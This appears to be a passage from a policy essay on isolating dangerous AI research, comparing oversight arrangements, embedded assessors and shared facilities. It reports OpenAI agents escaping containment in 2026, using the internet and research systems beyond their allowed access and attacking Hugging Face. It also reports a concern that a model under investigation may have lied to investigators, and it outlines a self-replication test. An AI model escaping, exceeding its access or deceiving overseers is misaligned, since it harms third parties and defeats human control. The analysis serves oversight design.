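In January 2023 the inspector general of the US health department published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. EcoHealth had passed about $1.8 million of that money to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan institute. NIH had recognised that some of the research might be risky and had told EcoHealth to stop the experiments and report immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the original.

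The auditors found that EcoHealth submitted one progress report nearly two years late and that NIH did not follow up promptly. NIH later said the report described virus growth that EcoHealth should have reported immediately, but EcoHealth disputed this. When NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory records, EcoHealth could not get them. The auditors concluded that NIH missed opportunities to monitor the research more effectively.

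The audit did not investigate the origin of Covid-19 or show that anything had escaped from the laboratory. NIH also deserves some of the blame, because an agency can follow up on a late report however many organisations are involved. But its agreement was with EcoHealth, so NIH had no direct way to make the laboratory hand over its records.

A parent company can usually obtain records from a subsidiary it owns outright, so it would be in a better position than NIH. A regulator whose powers covered only the parent would be in no better position, because it would have to rely on the parent to ask the right questions and pass on the answers. Some legal deadlines for reporting an accident also begin only when the parent finds out about it.

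The failures at NASA, Oak Ridge and EcoHealth involved different kinds of separation, so m can rise in several ways. We can't tell from these cases how often separation raises m, because they are famous examples and nobody has counted the isolated units where warnings got through.

### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

Outsiders already struggle to find out what happens inside AI companies, with or without a ring-fence. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security.

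OpenAI invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate its July 2026 containment failure. They had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million messages between AI agents, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

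OpenAI also limited what the researchers could examine. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They received much fuller data only towards the end, and Greenblatt wrote that this data greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

Three people could not read everything, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though Sol was one of the models under investigation. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them warning that they could not rule out Sol having lied to them. The models also gained further access to OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July, after the period the inquiry covered.

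METR has asked for much more in such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The limited inquiry was still useful. OpenAI had no obligation to let the researchers in, and their 91-page public report corrected a common misunderstanding of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the company under investigation chose the investigators, the dates and most of the evidence. If it had a separate unit for dangerous work, it could exclude that unit from a similar inquiry.

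OpenAI's staff had missed several earlier signs. Jackson and Ford report that in late May one team saw an agent use the internet when it should not have been able to. Another team found related activity on 27 June after an automated security alert. The company did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until about 20 July.

This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where different teams held different pieces of the evidence. The company in this case had not moved its dangerous research into an isolated unit, so leaving the work where it is does not guarantee that warnings will reach the right person. The m of an isolated unit should be compared with the m that a company already has, which may be high.

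### What Anthropic redacted

METR had much better access to Anthropic that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

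METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

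These redactions did not stop anyone at Anthropic from seeing the evidence, so they may not have affected m inside the company. But they made it harder for legislators, regulators and outside scientists to check METR's judgement before acting on it. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so readers who see only the verdict have to trust a difficult judgement. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists work out which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies that invite them.

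METR's access still revealed information missing from Anthropic's own publications. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, and also thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

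### Why a defined unit can be easier to oversee

Inspectors have to find a company's dangerous experiments before they can examine them. Before August 2026, some of OpenAI's evaluations could go unmonitored. If a developer confined high-risk research to a single computing cluster, the cluster's records would contain every run. The developer could also refuse to start a job there unless a monitor was working.

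Biosafety committees benefit from this kind of clarity because investigators must register their experiments in advance, and British bank supervisors benefit because ring-fenced banks report their finances separately. A small unit is also easier to staff, since a company can train a few dozen people thoroughly and have a safety officer who knows all of them.

Independence can also protect a warning. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to its wing. The accident investigation board, which Vaughan assisted, found that the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended an independent technical authority that would decide on any exception to the engineering requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for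 schedules or costs. The board also pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which a separate organisation checks whether managers have met the requirements.

The board wanted to separate the people assessing the danger from the people working to a deadline, while giving the assessors full access to the evidence. An AI company could do the same in an isolated unit by giving the unit's safety staff a budget that product managers do not control and a way to report directly to the board of directors. Without that budget, they would depend on other people's decisions as much as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

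Isolated teams can also become too comfortable with danger. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, NASA's engineers found it easier to accept similar damage on the next flight. Researchers who watch models attack their sandboxes every day could become just as complacent, and a closed unit has fewer newcomers to question this. Rotating staff through the unit would help, but it would also increase the number of people who know its secrets.

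### OpenAI's embedded assessors

AI companies have begun to use embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because the July incident arose much earlier in development.

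In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. METR would look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo would examine whether models could subvert their developers' control, and Transluce would review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire would study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compared to contract work.

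The assessors can see much more than an outsider but much less than an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's models can read those messages once its staff start using the models. Von Arx added that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

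Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who have noticed a problem may hesitate to raise it under this rule, and they are often the people an inspector most needs to meet. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

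Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

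*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that others could exploit. Developers may also request redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

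Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction would protect readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which employee accounts Apollo can publish.

Transluce controls the content of its report but is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. For an isolated unit, that restriction would cover almost everything, because deliberately misaligned models and models with their refusals removed are never released. Transluce could therefore assess OpenAI's most dangerous experiments without publishing any results about them.

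Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and, if those steps fail, directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and can stop a release. This is probably the best feature of the agreement for reducing m, because it gets the evidence to people who can act even when the public cannot see it. But those people are themselves part of OpenAI, and the power to stop a release does not obviously extend to stopping an experiment.

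Six people from Apollo were due to spend four months at OpenAI, but by early December the two organisations were already disputing the programme's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Researchers at Nightingale thought this might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI called the accusation a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo had no outside body that could settle the dispute.

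Anthropic has offered outside evaluators more. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Its terms had improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an earlier METR review, done under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and it could offer the next one worse terms.

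### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have had inspectors on site since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, expanded the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its rules have long required plant operators to give these resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Operators must not let staff announce that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

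Nuclear plant operators pay fees that fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they do not choose their inspectors. The NRC moves resident inspectors to different plants after several years so that they do not become too close to the people whose work they inspect. A resident inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to the NRC, which can order the plant to shut down.

| Outside reviewers | Who chooses them | What they can see | Limits on publication |
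|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and records, and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions and withhold confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
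| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | The NRC | Whatever a regular employee can | The NRC publishes its inspection reports but withholds sensitive security information |

Even this system can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were on site. The NRC's own review found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had, much as OpenAI's teams failed to do in 2026.

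Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job in some ways. Reactors change slowly, their operators follow detailed written requirements, and an inspector can compare a valve with its specification. An AI developer may change its models every few weeks, and most of the tests have no agreed safe limits. A resident inspector at an AI company would need more technical skill and have to rely more on judgement. A checklist would miss so much that access to staff and raw data becomes more important.

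### What has to cross the fence

Of the layers of separation, restrictions on information are the most likely to raise m, because they directly limit who can recognise a problem. A developer should therefore decide who needs to know about a hazard separately from who needs to know the trade secrets behind it. A network barrier need not hide anything from an inspector who can enter the building. A separate legal entity does not weaken oversight if inspectors, reporting duties and the power to demand records cover it as well as its parent.

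Oversight depends equally on how an isolated unit's records reach the outside. EcoHealth had to write and send its own progress reports, so NIH saw nothing when one did not arrive. An isolated cluster could instead send a live copy of its logs to safety staff who do not report to the unit's managers. Engineers can do this with a one-way link, hardware that can physically carry data only outward, so nobody can use it to send instructions in.

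A one-way link slightly weakens containment because information can still leave through it. The developer could make the link too slow to transmit a model's weights, and could connect it to a system that only stores and displays the logs. A full air gap avoids this risk but requires someone to monitor the work from inside the unit.

Someone who sees a warning must be able to stop the experiment or quickly reach a person who can. Thiokol's engineers saw the danger to *Challenger* but could not stop the launch. At OpenAI, the assessors' most useful right may be access to the board's committee, but a committee that meets occasionally could not respond to an escape that lasts a few hours. A duty officer with no stake in the research schedule could respond if the company let that officer halt a job without first asking the unit's managers.

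To catch slower problems, such as managers who repeatedly ignore near misses, inspectors need a scope that the company cannot narrow. Control over scope is the largest difference between embedded assessors and resident inspectors, and a more generous contract cannot entirely remove it.

With these features, separation could lower both p and m. If the isolated unit still halves p from 2% to 1%, and live monitoring from outside the unit cuts m from 10% to 5%, the chance of a missed escape falls from 0.2% to 0.05% a year. If only the unit's own managers can see its records, an m of 30%, as in the first example, looks more realistic.

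A developer can also measure m much more easily than p. Real escapes are too rare to give a reliable rate, but a safety team could stage harmless ones without warning the unit and record how many come to the attention of someone who can stop the job, and how quickly. If three out of ten never did, the company's rough estimate of m would be 30%. The true figure could be higher, because drills would miss any kind of escape that nobody thought to stage.

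## How do the possible arrangements compare?

A frontier developer could ring-fence its high-risk research in four main ways:

- leave the work where it is and isolate each computing job according to the danger of the model and the task, as OpenAI now does;
- create an internal unit with its own staff, computers and budget, whose head reports to the board;
- put that unit in a wholly owned subsidiary;
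- send the work to a facility that several companies share or a government runs.

A company can adopt any of these arrangements on its own except the shared facility, which needs other companies or a government to take part. Most published plans for a shared facility would move the development of advanced AI into it, not just dangerous experiments.

### Islands, consortia and a CERN for AI

Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) describes a thought experiment called the Island. Experts trying to build AI far beyond human ability would work in a highly secure, air-gapped facility. Building such AI anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell it only once it was provably safe. Hogarth, an investor with a small stake in Anthropic, thought money was driving the race between companies and wanted to remove the profit motive from research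 this dangerous.

Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have jointly run for about 70 years. CERN shows that countries can share an expensive machine, but it is a weaker precedent for a monopoly. Nobody had to outlaw rival colliders because hardly anyone could afford one. Several companies, however, already train frontier models with their own money.

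Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organisation based on a similar idea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Member countries would stop anyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The consortium's scientists would work in separate compartments, accept "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

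Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because an AI system can improve rapidly during training, so an overseer must be able to stop the training. OpenAI's containment failure in September 2026 supports that argument because it happened during training. But it doesn't follow that only one institution in the world should train such models. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising safety research could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They leave open whether governments would agree to ban training such models elsewhere.

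In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed building up more gradually through a civilian "CERN for AI", in which companies and countries would pool their computers and staff. The partners would first build data centres that met the highest of RAND's five security levels, then work out how to make very powerful AI safe, and only then combine their efforts to make it more capable. Brundage expects that somebody would steal what they had built if they took these steps in any other order.

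Brundage gave two practical reasons for pooling. The best security engineer in the field currently helps only one company, and a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when it found a problem without losing its lead. He also suggested a much smaller arrangement that would suit high-risk research better. Companies could form a joint venture to share a site's power supply and guards, with separate chips for each company. Each would still run its own experiments, but they would split the cost of security that one company might struggle to pay for alone.

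The plan closest to ring-fencing was *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It sorted AI work into three tiers modelled on biosafety levels. Companies could carry on with "green" work, such as building products on existing models, without interference. For "orange" work, such as training somewhat more powerful models, they would disclose their plans confidentially and accept audits. They could do "red" work only in air-gapped, government-owned data centres under official oversight.

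The foundation wanted researchers at these sites to push models to their limits and study failures such as deception. It called deliberately training AI to behave badly "too high risk for a private entity". Anthropic has since trained a misbehaving model, so at least one developer disagrees. The foundation also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, to see the dangers years early. A site with that job would create a new hazard as well as contain existing ones, and its safety would depend entirely on the air gap.

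*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to recommend ways to make a centralised US government AI project less dangerous if one happened. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Its main recommendations include a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse the training of a new model, and a pause that either technical staff or leaders could trigger. One team would estimate the risks, and different people would manage them. Staff could also raise a dissent anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it, not just record it.

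She also proposed an emergency channel modelled on one the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In that channel's first year, the time urgent messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A company could copy nearly all of this inside an ordinary internal unit, although only Congress could give the board legal force.

### Power, politics and a single point of failure

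Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, concluded very tentatively that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. A single project would have no such rivals and would probably work more closely with the US government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought adds that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could decide for itself whether to share power.

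Brundage replies that a project can keep its computers in one place and still divide control over them. For example, many governments might have to approve the most important decisions, and randomly chosen members of the public might make some of the others. Forethought had not seen a robust enough plan for this, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

This objection is much weaker for a site that only tests models. The companies would still build and sell competing models, so they could expose one another. But the site's operator would learn every company's weaknesses. If the law required a test before release, the operator could also hold back one company's model and approve another's.

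That makes the operator's independence important, and the American record in 2026 is not encouraging. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September the White House had wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A government that wants to review models before a close ally tests them is unlikely to send the weights to an international site, such as one in Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested.

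A shared facility could also become a single point of failure. If every company depended on it, a break-in, a fire or a political dispute would stop testing for all of them. When AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026, other evaluators could continue. Several smaller sites would reduce this risk, but each would need its own guards and specialists.

For now, the US government tests models through a voluntary programme. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government networks, has a key role and wants access to all models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported. Several proposals would go further:

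- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run classified tests. Developers would have to hand over weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.
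- IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends giving an expanded federal testing centre its own secure computers for evaluating companies' models.
- IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that federally funded research centres write guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

The last two proposals suggest that the government doesn't yet have all the secure computing it would need to run such a facility.

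### Testing whether a model can copy itself

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to know whether it can copy itself to another machine. The developer adopts the strict standard in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which rules out human help. It might also include a scenario added in the February 2026 version, in which the model faces persistent threats of termination.

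This experiment is awkward to contain. It needs two machines powerful enough to run a frontier model, and researchers have to give the model access to its own weights, which a company would normally avoid. If the model succeeds, somebody has to delete the new copy. The developer could first run a safer version in which the model copies and installs a small, harmless model instead of itself. That would test many of the same skills, but it would not show whether the model could get its own, much larger weights running.

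The table follows the full test through a sensible version of each arrangement.

| | Isolated job in the existing organisation | Internal unit | Subsidiary | Shared or government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | Research managers and a safety reviewer | The unit's safety officer, under rules the board sets | The subsidiary's directors, whom the parent appoints | The facility's board or a government agency |
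| Where do the weights go? | An isolated part of the main cluster | The unit's own cluster | Computers that the subsidiary owns or rents | Another organisation's site |
| Who watches? | The company's central monitoring team | The unit's staff, and outside safety staff who receive live logs | The subsidiary's staff, and the parent's if a contract allows it | The facility's staff, perhaps with a few of the developer's researchers |
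| Who can stop it? | Central safety staff and an automatic halt | The unit's duty officer, outside safety staff and an automatic halt | The subsidiary's staff, and the parent's if they have a direct control | The facility's staff, while the developer can only ask |
| Who learns the result? | The research team and its managers | The unit, the board and the people who must fix the problem | The subsidiary, and whoever the contract names at the parent | The facility and perhaps the government, while the developer gets a report |
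| Who pays for harm? | The company | The company | The subsidiary, and the parent if it gave a guarantee or was itself at fault | Whoever the contract, law or treaty makes responsible |

Safety approval is weakest when the work stays in the existing organisation, because the reviewer may report to a manager who is waiting for the model. An internal unit can solve this by having the reviewer report to the board. A subsidiary is not necessarily better, because its parent can ordinarily replace directors who refuse approval. The parent could give up that power, for example by giving an outsider a golden share, as Portland General Electric did.

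A shared facility is the most independent of product deadlines, but its staff know the model least. They might see it for only a few days, while the developer's researchers have watched it throughout training and may recognise odd behaviour sooner. Sending some of those researchers to the facility would help, just as embedding outside assessors in a company helps the company.

Congress has also considered giving the government a way to stop a model wherever it runs. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model the department considered too dangerous. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Companies would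 also have to maintain the technical means to stop their models. That requirement is probably more useful for an experiment like this one, because a model that was copying itself could finish long before the government issued an order.

The bill would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems. To cover a research subsidiary, Congress would need to count the whole group's revenue, as California does.

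Compensating people for harm is simple when the work stays inside the company. If a subsidiary does the work, compensation depends on the capital and guarantees behind the subsidiary. People can sue the US government only where it has agreed to let them, and international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a treaty or law that set up a public facility would have to include its own way of compensating people.

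### One more copy to guard

The strongest practical argument against moving the test is that the weights have to move too. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of having its best model stolen, while a better-guarded facility has a 0.5% chance. If the company sends a copy to the facility and keeps its own, the yearly chance of theft rises to about 2.5%, even though the facility is the safer site.

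Hogarth's Island and the MAGIC consortium would avoid this by allowing the most advanced models to exist only at a shared facility. If five such companies each held their own model, thieves would take one about every ten years on average. If all five models were at the shared facility, thieves would break in about once in 200 years and take all five, an average of one model every 40 years. The monopoly looks much better on these figures, and would lose its advantage only if the facility's yearly chance of a theft reached 2%.

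According to Forethought, a single project would have more money for security and fewer systems to defend than separate projects would, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees for an attacker to target than the separate projects did. Forethought could not tell whether theft would become more or less likely overall.

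A testing facility can keep the extra risk small by holding the weights only briefly. If it holds them for two weeks instead of a year, the extra risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.02%, provided that the staff delete them afterwards. This assumes that theft is equally likely at any time. The risk would be higher if a spy knew the timetable and could plan the theft for those two weeks.

For many other experiments, the facility's researchers could use the model remotely, as outside cyber evaluators already do. That doesn't work for the full self-replication test, because the model must have access to its own weights to copy them.

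An internal unit and a subsidiary, which both use a separate cluster, have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each needs its own copy of the weights, although the company can at least apply the same security rules to both clusters. An isolated job on the main cluster adds the least to the problem, since the weights are already there.

### Getting the findings back

Suppose the model passes the test, showing that it can copy itself. How much the developer's main team can do about it depends on what the facility tells them. If they learn only that the model passed, they can delay its release and tighten security, but they can't see which step to block. A full transcript would show them every step, but it would also be a useful guide for anyone who wanted to help a model escape.

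The isolated unit could send back, for example, a list of the weaknesses the model exploited or a detector trained on the transcripts. Anthropic built its nuclear filter similarly, from what the US nuclear agency could share. This works best when the unit knows what the main team needs, so a few people should work with both.

Secrecy makes it harder to get findings back to developers from a government site. The U.S. Senate bill would give each developer a formal report identifying the risks, but the testing would be classified, and engineers without security clearances might not be allowed to read the details they needed. The public might learn even less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

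The developer also has to test its repair by sending new weights to the facility and waiting again. If each round took 21 days, the notice period in Warner's bill, five rounds would take 15 weeks. Researchers using an isolated job on the main cluster might finish a round in a day or two. A slow facility is therefore better suited to a final check on a nearly finished model than to the repeated experiments researchers run while still trying to understand a problem.

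### A biology experiment

Laboratory biology changes the comparison because part of the danger is a physical material. To test whether its model helps inexperienced people grow a virus, an AI company would need a suitable laboratory, trained supervisors and a safe way to treat waste, and it probably has none of these.

The model's weights can stay on the developer's isolated computers while participants work at an established university or contract laboratory, because participants only need to ask the model questions. The laboratory's biosafety committee approves the bench work, and the developer's safety staff approve the use of a reduced-safeguard model. A biosafety officer watches the participants, and the developer monitors their conversations with the model.

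Either side should be able to stop the whole experiment. Participants should stop questioning the model if the biosafety officer sees a spill, and stop bench work if the model starts giving much more dangerous advice than anyone expected. The contract also needs to specify who pays for each harm, since an infected participant and a stolen transcript would be different harms with different causes.

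The most sensitive result is the model's advice combined with the record of which advice worked. The laboratory needs its own safety records, and the developer needs to know how much the model helped, but only a few people need both sets of details. The laboratory and the developer could publish an overall success rate without the steps.

A new subsidiary with its own laboratory looks like a poor choice for this work. GovAI warns that AI may increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as new entrants and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without the capacity to do so safely. A subsidiary of a rich AI company would have the money, but it would still be a new entrant and could take years to gain the experience an established laboratory already has.

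### Gains, costs and conditions

| Arrangement | Gains | Costs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation by workload | Covers ordinary training as well as obviously dangerous tests. Adds no new site, and findings return quickly. | Slows research across the company, as OpenAI found. Product managers may keep control of deadlines. | Staff test the barriers often, no shared service bypasses them, and an automatic halt works. |
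| Internal unit | Gives inspectors a clear list of experiments and protects safety staff from product deadlines. Leaves the company liable. | Duplicates computers and staff, and adds a copy of the weights. Misses dangers that arise in ordinary training. | The unit controls its budget, safety staff outside it receive live logs, and the board hears warnings directly. |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Can offer everything an internal unit does, with separate accounts and, if the parent agrees, directors whom it can't easily replace. | Can leave injured people unpaid and open gaps in reporting duties. The two companies must negotiate over shared systems. | The parent guarantees the subsidiary's debts, inspectors can enter both companies, and accidents reach the parent within hours. |
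| Shared or government facility | Can afford stronger security, use secret knowledge and resist commercial pressure. | Attracts better attackers, returns findings slowly and may stop testing for everyone if it fails. Political pressure can replace commercial pressure. | Weights stay briefly and staff verify their deletion, more than one site exists, the law protects the operator's independence, and the developer's engineers can read the results. |
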